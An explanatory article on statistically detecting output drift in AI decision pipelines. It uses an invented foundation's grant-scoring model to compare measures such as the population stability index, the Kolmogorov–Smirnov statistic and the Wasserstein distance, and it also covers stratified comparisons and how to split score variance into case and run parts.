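# Detecting Drift in the Outputs of Long-Running AI Decision Pipelines

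## What a decision pipeline is and how its outputs can change

An AI decision pipeline is an automated process in which one or more AI models turn a stream of cases, such as loan requests, insurance claims or bids for research money, into scores or verdicts. It can run for months while people read only a few of its decisions, and in that time its outputs can change without any component reporting an error. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, calls the harmful changes silent failures, in which the system stays up and returns valid answers while their quality falls.

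Output drift is a lasting change in the distribution of a pipeline's scores or verdicts, whatever its cause. To detect it, an operator compares new outputs with past outputs from a reference period chosen as the standard. The comparison is difficult because outputs vary by chance every day, because earlier decisions influence later ones when a pipeline keeps notes on them, and because a change in the outputs may be the correct response to a change in the cases.

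### One application, from arrival to record

Suppose a foundation receives 200 grant applications a day. A language model scores each one from 0 to 10, and the foundation funds every application that scores 7 or more. Real funders have been more cautious. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain in which an algorithm flags immature proposals and suggests that a human overseer remove them. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, plans a trial that will compare an AI's conclusions with people's decisions on past applications only, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*.

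For example, suppose an application proposes to study salt in groundwater. The software searches the memory store for the five most similar applications and their scores. The memory store is the database where the pipeline keeps past cases, verdicts and lessons. The software adds the search results to the model's prompt, along with the scoring rubric and the new application. The model returns a score of 7.4 and two sentences of reasons. Ordinary code then compares the score with the cut-off and marks the application as funded. Finally, the pipeline saves the application's text, score, reasons and verdict in the memory store, where a later search may find them for another groundwater proposal.

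A second run on the same application might well return 6.9, since language models pick their words partly at random. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tried six models on 2,267 real UK applications. They submitted each proposal up to ten times per model, with small changes of wording, and averaged the results, because a single score carries so much chance. It makes sense, then, to treat a score as a draw from a distribution, meaning the range of possible scores together with the probability of each:

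sₜ ~ Q( · | xₜ, m, p, rₜ)

The score sₜ of application number t is drawn from a distribution Q that depends on the application xₜ, the model m and the software that serves it, the prompt p, and the records rₜ that the search found in the memory store at that moment. The foundation funds the application if sₜ ≥ c, where c is the cut-off. The new record then goes into the store, so the store is slightly different when application t + 1 is scored. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes much the same loop for any AI agent with a memory and warns that one bad record can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

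A whole month of scores also has a distribution. In the foundation's reference period, the mean, or average, was 6.2, and the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean) was 1.8. The scores followed the bell-shaped normal curve fairly closely, so about two thirds lay within one standard deviation of the mean, between 4.4 and 8.0. With these figures, 33% of applications reach the cut-off, and the foundation makes about 66 grants a day.

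### Where a change can start

A change in the mix of cases, the model or its serving software, the prompt or rubric, the retrieved context, or the cut-off can change a pipeline's outputs.

The mix of cases a pipeline receives changes when outside conditions change. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reported that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications in the Starting Grant call that closed in October 2026, up 60% in a year. The council had just widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone up to ten years past it. Mari Moora, a former evaluator for the council, said that average quality had not risen with the numbers, and that she had reviewed many more applications that looked largely machine-written. At 12 other funders, applications in 2025 were on average 57% above the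 2022 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). A pipeline can also change the cases it receives. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Moora warned that researchers may start to tailor their applications to what they think an algorithm expects.

The model in a pipeline can change while its name stays the same. Many operators rent a model from a provider over the internet and cannot see the system that runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 such rented endpoints, from 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. It used a cheap test that requests a single token (the word fragment a model produces at each step) and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to it. The test found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. These remain unconfirmed because the two providers quoted in the paper would not discuss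 details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

Changing the prompt can change a pipeline's scores even when the model and the inputs stay the same. Thelwall and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 27B score the same 282 applications on a six-point scale, using a long and a short version of the instructions. The mean score was 4.82 with the long version and 4.41 with the short one, and the standard deviations were 0.29 and 0.47. Changing the model had an effect of similar size. With the long instructions, the smaller Gemma 3 12B averaged 4.61 on those applications and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B averaged 5.09.

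The retrieved context changes even if nobody changes the pipeline, because the memory store grows by 200 records a day. For the same application, the pipeline may retrieve five weak neighbours in January and five strong ones in June. These records are shared context, which is text used in several decisions or by several agents, so one odd record can affect many later scores.

Changing the cut-off, which is not part of the model, can also change the pipeline's outputs. The European Research Council's provisional budget would pay for about 373 Starting Grants, roughly one for every 20 applications. If the invented foundation had to be that selective, its cut-off would rise from 7 to about 9.2, and it would reject most of the applications it now approves, even though every score would stay the same.

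An operator who watches only one of these places will miss changes that begin in the others. Monitoring is usually incomplete in this way. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the application that uses the output, and none of their 94 sources covers monitoring of all five.

### Three patterns in the scores

Whatever its source, the change tends to affect the scores in one of three patterns or a mixture of them. The figures below assume normally distributed scores and a cut-off of 7.

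| | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with the previous score | Grants per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 66 |
| Shift in level | 6.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 78 |
| Loss of spread | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 50 |
| Dependence on earlier decisions | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 66 |

The easiest change to picture is a shift in level, such as every score rising by 0.3. No single applicant would notice, but the foundation would make 12 more grants a day.

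Variance collapse is a lasting fall in how much decisions differ, whether from case to case, from run to run or from agent to agent. When scores lose spread, the average stays the same but the scores move closer to it. An operator who charts only the mean sees a flat line, even though a quarter of the grants have gone because fewer applications reach the cut-off of 7. Had the cut-off been 5, below the mean, the same narrowing would have raised the share of approvals from 75% to 84%.

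Growing dependence on earlier decisions is harder to catch, since the mean, the standard deviation and the number of grants can all stay the same. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. At a correlation of 0.3, an application that comes straight after a 9 has an expected score of 7.0 and a 51% chance of funding. The same application straight after a 4 has an expected score of 5.5 and a 20% chance. One possible cause is anchoring, the influence of an earlier number or verdict on a new judgment. A harmless possibility is that similar applications may arrive together, for example near a deadline. In either case, a month's histogram (the chart of how many applications got each score) looks the same as in the reference period. The "distribution" in the definition of output drift therefore has to include how each score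 depends on earlier ones, or this pattern would not count as drift.

### Telling change from chance

The mean score of 200 applications varies around 6.2 from day to day. If the scores are independent of each other, the daily mean has a standard deviation of 1.8 divided by the square root of 200, or about 0.13. On 95 days out of 100, the mean will be between 5.95 and 6.45, and the number of grants will be between about 53 and 79. A Thursday with a mean of 6.4 and 75 grants is within this normal variation.

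A real shift to 6.5 would push the daily mean out of that band on about two days in three, so one day's figure is weak evidence either way. Over a week of 1,000 applications, chance moves the mean by only about 0.06, so a rise of 0.3 is easy to see.

A false alarm is an alarm that sounds when nothing has changed. If the operator investigates whenever the daily mean is more than two standard deviations from 6.2, an unchanged pipeline will cause a false alarm about one day in 22. Limits at three standard deviations cut that to one day in 370, but real changes take longer to detect. These rates assume that the scores are independent. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.3, the daily mean varies more, and two-standard-deviation limits calculated for independent scores give a false alarm about one day in seven.

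Real changes can go unnoticed for weeks because they look like ordinary variation. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Claude Code is not a decision pipeline, but the causes were of kinds that can also affect one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and shipped a faulty caching change on March 26. On April 16 it added a prompt instruction to make answers shorter, which reduced the quality of the code. Anthropic wrote that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and that the early reports were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. The company's own tests missed all three problems,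 partly because, according to InfoQ (2026), the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

Factories faced this problem a century ago. In a memo of May 1924, Walter Shewhart, who worked on the quality of telephone equipment, sketched the control chart. An engineer plots a measurement over time, draws a centre line and two limits, and looks for a special cause only when a point falls outside the limits or the points form a pattern. Shewhart knew that engineers who adjusted a machine after every small variation made its output more variable. Machine learning later added the idea of concept drift, a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the right answers. For example, a spam filter trained to detect lottery scams becomes less accurate when scammers start writing better messages.

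Language models with histories fit neither frame neatly. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model as a dependent sequence, in which each response is drawn from a distribution that depends on the prompt and everything that came before. The grant score formula is a small example. Many standard guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information, and that assumption is hard to defend when users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back in. Drift can also start in places the concept-drift literature doesn't usually consider, such as the retrieval system and the feedback loop. Xie proposes computing one number from each interaction and monitoring that series for a lasting departure from its reference behaviour. This is a position paper with no experiments,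 but it gives the subject a sensible statistical basis.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) makes a more specific proposal. It combines 12 measures, such as the similarity of answers over time and the rate of agreement between agents, into an Agent Stability Index between 0 and 1, and declares drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. All the results come from 847 simulated workflows, so the reported fall in task success from 87% to 51% should not be taken as a rate for working systems. The index also treats agreement between agents as a sign of stability, so it would overrate the stability of agents that had begun to copy one another.

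### Drift and harm

Rath defines agent drift as a degradation, but output drift is not necessarily bad. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tracked credit scores for loans from the US company Lending Club with the population stability index, a binned measure of the distance between two score distributions that is zero when they match. The index rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018, a very large change that the paper attributes to real changes in borrowers and lending standards. Similarly, if weak machine-written applications flooded the invented foundation, its mean score should fall, and it would be worrying if the mean stayed at 6.2.

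Scores can also stay steady while the decisions get worse. Suppose the applications look the same but the methods they propose have stopped working. The model keeps giving them high scores, so the score chart stays flat. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the general point for risk decisions that measures that detect a change in the cases cannot detect a change in how cases relate to outcomes.

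Ground truth, meaning the correct answers or the eventual outcomes, is often unavailable when it is needed, even though comparing decisions with it is the most direct way to settle the matter. Naveed and colleagues found that labels arrive late, for only some cases, or never, and that the system's own interventions can alter them. Grant funding has most of these problems. Funded projects take years to report results, and rejected ones usually leave no results to inspect.

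Even a complete record of results would not give the right scores. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a sound vaccine proposal may fail because of unforeseeable side effects, so judging it by its outcome would be unfair. Expert opinion is the usual substitute, but it is noisy. In their data, different reviewers' scores for the same applications had an average correlation of only 0.24. The correlation was 0.38 among members of the funding panels, who could see the reviews.

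## Comparing the scores of two periods

Without timely outcomes, an operator usually has to start with the scores. The common measures summarize the difference between scores from the reference period and a recent period as one number, which the operator compares with the values that chance alone would produce.

The examples here compare two days with 200 applications each or two weeks with 1,000 each. A measure's 5% limit is the value that an unchanged pipeline would exceed in 5% of comparisons, provided the scores are independent.

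### Means, curves and verdict counts

The difference in means is the easiest measure to compute and explain. With n recent scores and m reference scores, all with standard deviation σ, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of

σ √(1/n + 1/m)

For two days, the standard error of the difference is 0.18 points, so the 5% limit is 0.35, and the operator would detect a real rise of 0.3 in only about 40% of comparisons. For two weeks, the limit is 0.16, and the operator would detect the same rise in about 96% of comparisons. The measure does not detect a narrowing of the scores' spread.

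The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses the whole distribution. For every score s, the operator works out F(s), the share of applications that scored s or less, in each period. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|

If every score rises by 0.3, the share of applications scoring 6.35 or below falls from 53.3% to 46.7%. This is the largest gap at any score, so D is 0.066. That is above the 5% limit for comparing one week with another (0.061) but below the limit for comparing one day with another (0.136). D also responds to a loss of spread. It is 0.05 whether 5% of applications drop from 6 to 5 or from 6 to 0, so it does not measure how far scores have moved.

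The Wasserstein distance is the area between the same two curves:

W = ∫ |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)| ds

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 5% of applications from 6 to 5 gives 0.05, and moving them from 6 to 0 gives 0.30. The result is in points on the scoring scale, so it is easy to explain to a funding committee. However, there is no simple table of limits for it, because the values it takes when nothing has changed depend on how the scores are distributed. For the foundation, two days with no underlying change would differ by about 0.23 points on average.

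The usual way to find the limit is a permutation test. The operator pools the 400 scores, splits them at random into two groups of 200, computes W, and repeats the split and calculation several thousand times. The 5% limit is the value of W that only one split in 20 exceeds. W still has the weakness of counting a one-point shift the same at the bottom of the scale as at the cut-off.

Verdicts are what applicants receive, so it makes sense to compare them directly. The chi-square statistic compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if both periods had the same funding rate:

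χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose the foundation funds 66 of 200 applications on one day and 78 of 200 on another. At a common rate of 36%, it would fund 72 and reject 128 each day, and comparing the actual counts with these gives a χ² of 1.56. The 5% limit for a two-by-two table is 3.84, so the difference could easily be chance. If the same rates held for two five-day weeks, the foundation would fund 330 applications in one and 390 in the other, and χ² would be 7.8, which is above the limit.

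The rates are identical in both comparisons, so a large χ² is evidence that something changed but doesn't measure how much. *Critical issues with the Pearson's chi-square test* (2025) gives a small table whose χ² rises from 2.43 to 4.86, crossing the limit, when every count doubles. Verdict counts also leave out most of the information in the scores. An application whose score falls from 6.9 to 2 adds nothing to χ², because the foundation rejects it either way.

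### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble those on whom the bank built its scoring model. The operator divides the scale into B bins, and finds the share of scores in each bin in the reference period (q) and in the recent period (p). Then

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every term is zero or positive, because p − q and ln(p/q) always have the same sign. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, show, the formula is the same as the Jeffreys divergence, which adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how poorly one distribution describes another) in both directions.

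Suppose the foundation divides the scores into five bins that each held 20% of applications in the reference period. On a recent day, the bins contain 31, 36, 40, 43 and 50 of the 200 applications, which is roughly what a rise of 0.3 in the scores would produce.

| Score | Reference share q | Recent share p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.7 | 0.200 | 0.155 | −0.045 | −0.255 | 0.0115 |
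| 4.7 to 5.7 | 0.200 | 0.180 | −0.020 | −0.105 | 0.0021 |
| 5.7 to 6.7 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.7 to 7.7 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.015 | 0.072 | 0.0011 |
| Above 7.7 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |

The products add up to a PSI of about 0.026.

The choice of bins strongly affects the result. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (Du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example in which ten bins that each held 10% now hold 5% and 15% alternately. The PSI is 0.275, but if the analyst merges neighbouring bins to make five, it is exactly 0. If a bin is empty in one period, the PSI is infinite because ln(p/q) is infinite. The analyst can merge that bin with its neighbour or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each period with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

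PSI also treats the bins as unordered categories, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. If 5% of applications leave the bottom bin of the table, the PSI is the same whether they all go to the next bin up or to the top one. PSI also does not depend on what a bin means for the decision. Folpmers (2021) criticizes it for this when discussing credit grades in *Probability of Default Pros and Cons of the Population Stability Index*, and the criticism applies equally to a funding cut-off.

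The next table shows the five measures for two of the patterns from the grant example. The values are the true distances, without chance variation, except in the chi-square row, which uses the expected daily counts.

| Measure | Every score rises by 0.3 | Standard deviation falls from 1.8 to 1.2 | 5% limit for two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.136 |
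| Wasserstein distance | 0.30 | 0.48 | From permutation |
| Chi-square on verdicts | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.84 |
| PSI with ten equal bins | 0.027 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

PSI is good at detecting a loss of spread, because the outermost bins empty quickly, but poor at detecting a small shift in level. There are also tests designed only for spread. All five measures would be zero for the remaining pattern, dependence on earlier decisions. This dependence also makes the limits too low.

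### Whole-number scores and ties

The invented foundation's model returns decimals, but many real pipelines have the model return a whole number, and these scores bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 models rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts. On a scale of 1 to 10, one of the steadier models, Qwen2.5 70B, gave both responses the same score in 44% of pairs, and even the worse responses averaged between 7 and 8. The bunching varies by model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models used most of a 10-point scale to grade mathematical solutions, while Qwen3-235B put most of its scores near 10.

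Comparing means works well with whole-number scores. Rounding the foundation's scores to whole numbers would raise their standard deviation only from 1.80 to about 1.82, and the formula for the limit would still apply. Chi-square and PSI also work, with one bin for each score. Ten equally filled bins are impossible if 40% of applications get an 8, so the operator should instead merge the rare scores until every bin has an expected count of at least 5. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) give this minimum in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, but prefer 10 for skewed distributions.

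The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov limits are unsuitable here because they assume that no two scores are equal. When many scores are tied, the limits are too high and the test misses changes it should find. The correct limits depend on the share of applications at each score, as Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) note in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, so they have to come from simulation. A permutation test handles ties without adjustment and also works for the Wasserstein distance. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring software has similarly settled on Kolmogorov–Smirnov for continuous measures and PSI for discrete ones.

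Ties at the cut-off need a separate check. If the foundation rounded its scores, about 20% of applications would get exactly 7. If half of those became 6s, the funding rate would drop from 43% to 33%, but the mean would fall by only 0.1, so the size of the change would be obvious only from the verdict counts.

Both periods must also use the same scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers a model could use when grading answers, then converted all the scores to a common 100-point scale. 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on an ordinary five-point scale. An operator who switches from a 5-point to a 10-point rubric therefore needs a new reference period, since rescaling the old scores won't make them comparable.

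### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

Most users interpret PSI by a rule of thumb. Below 0.10 there is no change worth acting on, between 0.10 and 0.25 the operator should investigate, and above 0.25 the model may need rebuilding. Potgieter and colleagues trace these numbers to a worked example in E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, which contains no statistical argument for them. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) observes that people use them without regard to how often they give false alarms or miss changes.

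The PSI limits have also changed as people copied them. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2, as does Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software. Sudjianto and Burakov cite limits of 0.02 and 0.10. A PSI of 0.12 is therefore a minor change by *Metric Hub*'s limits, but a reason to recalibrate a credit scoring model by Sudjianto and Burakov's.

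It is possible to calculate what the limits imply. When p and q are close, ln(p/q) is roughly (p − q)/q, so each term of the PSI becomes roughly (p − q)²/q. This is the same form as a term of the chi-square statistic. For an unchanged pipeline with independent scores, it follows that

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom

The last part is a random quantity whose average is B − 1. Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula with 10,000 simulated comparisons, each using ten bins and 500 scores per side. The average PSI was 0.0183, and the formula predicts 0.0180.

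In the five-bin example, 1/n + 1/m is 0.01, so an unchanged pipeline would have an average PSI of 0.04, which is higher than the observed 0.026. The 5% limit is 0.095, which is 0.01 times the chi-square value for 4 degrees of freedom (9.488 in Purdue University's *Critical Values for Chi-Square Distribution*). The results for ten equally filled bins are as follows.

| Scores in each period | Average PSI with no change | 5% limit | Chance of exceeding 0.10 with no change |
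|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.090 | 0.169 | 35% |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | Practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | Practically 0 |

An operator who compared pairs of days would see a PSI above 0.10 about one time in three even when nothing was wrong. Comparing each day with a month of 6,000 reference scores would cut this to about 2%. With 10,000 scores a side, 0.10 is about 30 times the 5% limit, the value that PSI would exceed by chance 5% of the time. PSI for an unchanged pipeline falls as the sample size grows, contrary to the warning on Minitab's page that it tends to increase.

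Simulations support the arithmetic for both small and large samples. Potgieter and colleagues treated the reference shares as known exactly and drew new samples in ten bins. With 50 cases and no change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples. When they introduced a real change with a true PSI of 0.10, only 0.03% of samples of 500 cases reached 0.25. This is expected, because a larger sample brings the measured PSI closer to its true value, and it is a failure only if a change of that size matters. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated unchanged populations a million times at each of four sample sizes from 1,000 upwards, and no PSI reached 0.10.

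Replacing the rule of thumb with the correct limit removes the excess false alarms but does not make PSI sensitive. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be 0.45 points for the foundation. PSI detected the shift in 32% of trials with 200 scores in each sample and in 96% with 1,000. A comparison of means would detect it about 70% of the time with 200. The formula was slightly inaccurate in the smaller samples, where the false-alarm rate was 5.6%. Jensen–Shannon divergence gave fewer false alarms in those samples (4.3%) but detected the shift only 27% of the time.

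### What a PSI of 0.10 does to the funding rate

With enough data, chance is no longer the difficulty. The 0.10 rule then fails because it permits changes that matter. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the PSI before binning has a simple form:

PSI = (shift in the mean / σ)²

Setting this to 0.10 gives a shift of 0.316 standard deviations, or 0.57 points for the foundation. The mean would rise from 6.2 to 6.77, and the funding rate from about 33% to 45%. The foundation would be making 24 extra grants a day while its monitoring chart still showed no change worth acting on. A PSI of 0.25 corresponds to a shift of 0.9 points and a funding rate of 52%. Binning the scores can only lower the PSI, so in practice the scores can shift slightly more than this before the PSI reaches these limits.

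A shift with the same PSI can have almost no effect on decisions when the cut-off is different. If the foundation's cut-off were 2, nearly every application would pass both before and after a shift of 0.57 points. Therefore, no single PSI limit can be right for every pipeline, or even for two pipelines with identical scores but different cut-offs.

An operator needs to compute both the sampling distribution, to see whether chance could explain the difference in scores, and the effect at the cut-off, to see whether the difference matters. In the comparison of two weeks with 330 and 390 grants, the funding rate rose by 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 10.2 points, or about 4 to 20 extra grants a day, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the foundation can afford only five extra grants a day, it probably has a problem, though another week of data would help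 confirm this more than another index would.

### Proposed replacements

Critics of PSI have suggested measures that are easier to interpret. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) shows why a standard significance test is not enough. When the share of men among 100,000 bank customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, even though the change is too small to matter to a bank. The paper proposes the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two periods' shares in each bin. In the five-bin example, the overlap is 0.155 + 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.935, so the two periods differ by 6.5% of applications.

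Their other proposal is an average effect size, which divides the change in each bin by √(q(1 − q)) and does not grow with the sample size. They recommend a threshold of 0.1, again a rule of thumb. In one of their simulations, six customer characteristics each shifted by about 5%. The 0.1 threshold missed several of these changes, and only 0.05 detected them all. PSI stayed below 0.025 for all six. The overlap was between 0.93 and 0.96, close to the true value of 0.95, which is a good reason to report it.

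Du Pisanie and Visagie had earlier suggested comparing the largest relative change in any bin with a tolerance chosen by the business. Small bins can cause false alarms with this method. In the 2023 simulations, a tolerance of 20% flagged customers' income as unstable although its distribution had not changed, because one income group contained only about 3% of customers.

The Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) is the sum of (p − q)²/q over the bins. Potgieter and colleagues treat the reference shares q as known. The user chooses a tolerance δ, the most that any bin's share may change without concern, and a larger change Mδ that would be serious. Two limits are then calculated from the non-central chi-square distribution, which describes the statistic when there is a real change of a given size. Results below the lower limit are green, those above the upper limit are red, and those in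 between are amber. With their settings, a change of δ in every bin produces a red result 5% of the time, and a change of 2δ produces a green result 10% of the time. Simulations with 100,000 samples for each size of change gave rates close to these.

On data from a South African financial company, PRS and the Lewis limits often disagreed. One portfolio had 2,000 borrowers in ten grades. Each grade should have contained 200 borrowers, but the counts ranged from 160 to 250. The PSI was 0.020, well inside the safe zone, but PRS gave red. Another portfolio had 50 borrowers in five grades, which should have contained 10 each but contained 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI was 0.310, high enough to call for rebuilding the model, but PRS gave amber. We can't tell from these cases which method was right, because nobody knew whether the scoring had become less accurate.

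For a decision pipeline, the main difficulty is choosing δ. Potgieter and colleagues recommend 0.7 times the standard error of a bin's share, which shrinks as the sample grows. The tolerance is 4 percentage points for 50 cases in five bins, but only 0.15 points for 10,000 cases in 20 bins. A funder has no reason to tolerate less change when more applications arrive. The amber zone is also very easy to enter. For 200 applications in five equal bins, the limits are about 0.019 and 0.064, and an unchanged pipeline would exceed the lower limit on about 45% of days and the upper limit, which signals red, on about 1%. An operator could instead derive δ from the largest acceptable change in the funding rate and find the limits by simulation.

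### Comparing like with like

Comparing all the scores together can make a change in the cases look like a change in the scorer. Suppose 60% of the foundation's applicants are established researchers with a mean score of 7.0, and 40% are first-time applicants with a mean of 5.0. The overall mean is 6.2. If a new outreach programme brings the groups to 50% each, the overall mean falls to 6.0 even though the model scores every application as before.

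The remedy is to compare scores within strata, meaning groups of similar cases, such as applicants at the same career stage or in the same field. If w is a stratum's share of the applications and μ is its mean score, the change in the overall mean splits exactly into two sums over the strata:

Change = Σ w_ref (μ_new − μ_ref) + Σ (w_new − w_ref) μ_new

The sum with w_ref in front is the change within strata, weighted by the old mix, and the other sum is the effect of the new mix. In the example, the change within strata is 0, so the mix accounts for the whole fall of 0.2. The same split works for funding rates. To compare whole distributions, the operator can reweight the recent scores so that every stratum has its old share, then compute the Wasserstein distance or PSI. The operator can find the limit by shuffling scores between periods only within each stratum.

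Comparing scores within strata also reveals changes that cancel out in the overall mean. Suppose the mix stays the same, but established researchers' scores rise by 0.4 and first-time applicants' scores fall by 0.6. The overall mean is still 6.2, but with a standard deviation of about 1.5 in each group, the share of first-time applicants who get funding falls from about 9% to 4%. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues built a similar example for credit scoring by changing how many enquiries and credit cards applicants had, so that the two changes pushed the risk score in opposite directions. The PSI was 0.095 and 0.205 for those two characteristics but only 0.019 for the final risk groups, and the average predicted default rate fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%.

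A change confined to one small group is easy to miss in the overall average. If hydrology proposals make up 10% of applications and the model starts to score them one point lower, the overall mean falls by 0.1. Between one week and the next, that is a difference of only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Comparing only the 100 hydrology scores from each week gives a difference of about 3.9 standard errors.

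Stratifying makes each sample smaller and requires more tests. With ten fields, a day's 200 applications leave 20 in each, or two per bin in a ten-bin PSI, so it is better to compare means and funding rates over a week or more. Ten separate tests at the 5% level would also produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Lowering the level to 0.5% for each test reduces this to about 5%, but repeating the tests every day requires a further correction.

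The strata should be based on facts that the pipeline cannot alter, such as the call an applicant entered or the date of their doctorate. If the scoring model also assigns the field labels, an update could move proposals between strata and make the mix appear to change when it had not. Even with sound strata, a change in scores does not prove that the model changed, because the cases within a stratum can change too. If weak machine-written proposals became more common in every field, every stratum's mean would fall, just as it would if the model had become stricter.

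## Measuring a fall in decision variance

Suppose the standard deviation of the foundation's scores falls from 1.8 to 1.1 but the mean stays at 6.2, so a chart of the mean shows no change. The share of applications that reach the cut-off of 7 drops from about 33% to 23%, and the foundation makes 47 grants a day instead of 66. If every score moved towards the mean in the same proportion, the groundwater proposal that scored 7.4 would now score 6.9, and the 19 applicants a day who lose their grants would previously have scored between 7.0 and about 7.5.

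The fall could have a serious cause, such as the model no longer telling strong applications from weak ones, or a trivial one, such as an engineer reducing the randomness in its answers. To find out which, the operator has to split the variance (the square of the standard deviation) into its parts.

### Variance between cases and between runs

Scores differ because applications differ, and also because the same application can get a different score each time the model reads it. The two variances add up:

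σ²_total = σ²_case + σ²_run

The case variance is the variance of the applications' long-run average scores. The run variance is the variance of repeated scores around those averages. The foundation normally scores each application once, so its records give only the sum of the two variances.

To estimate the parts, the operator draws n applications at random and scores each one k times with the same prompt and the same retrieved records. These extra scores must stay out of the memory store, or they would become context for later decisions. If sᵢⱼ is the score of application i in run j, s̄ᵢ is that application's average, and s̄ is the overall average, the estimates are

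σ²_run = Σ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ)² / [n(k − 1)]

σ²_case = Σ (s̄ᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) − σ²_run / k

The last term removes the run variance that remains after averaging k scores. The following example uses four applications and three runs.

| Application | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.62 |
| B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.98 |
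| C | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.72 |
| D | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 0.56 |

The squared deviations add up to 2.88, and dividing by 4 × 2 gives a run variance of 0.36. The four averages have a variance of 3.00, so the case variance is 3.00 − 0.36/3 = 2.88. The total variance is 3.24, which is a standard deviation of 1.8, and differences between applications account for 89% of that variance. Four applications are far too few for monitoring. With 50, the estimated standard deviation between cases has a standard error of about 10%, and with 200 it is about 5%.

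Removing all the run variance would lower the foundation's standard deviation only to 1.70, so a fall to 1.1 must come mostly from lower case variance. If the run variance were still 0.36, the case variance would have dropped from 2.88 to 0.85. The ranking would also be less reliable, because a second run would reverse the order of two randomly chosen applications 25% of the time, compared with 15% before.

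A fall in case variance suggests that the model has become worse at separating strong cases from weak ones, whereas a fall in run variance may only mean less noise, which is usually welcome.

The shares depend on the cases as well as the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each on a 10-point scale. Run variance made up 44.7% of the total, although the standard deviation between runs was only 0.60, the same as in the foundation example. The answers were all good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so scores varied little between cases.

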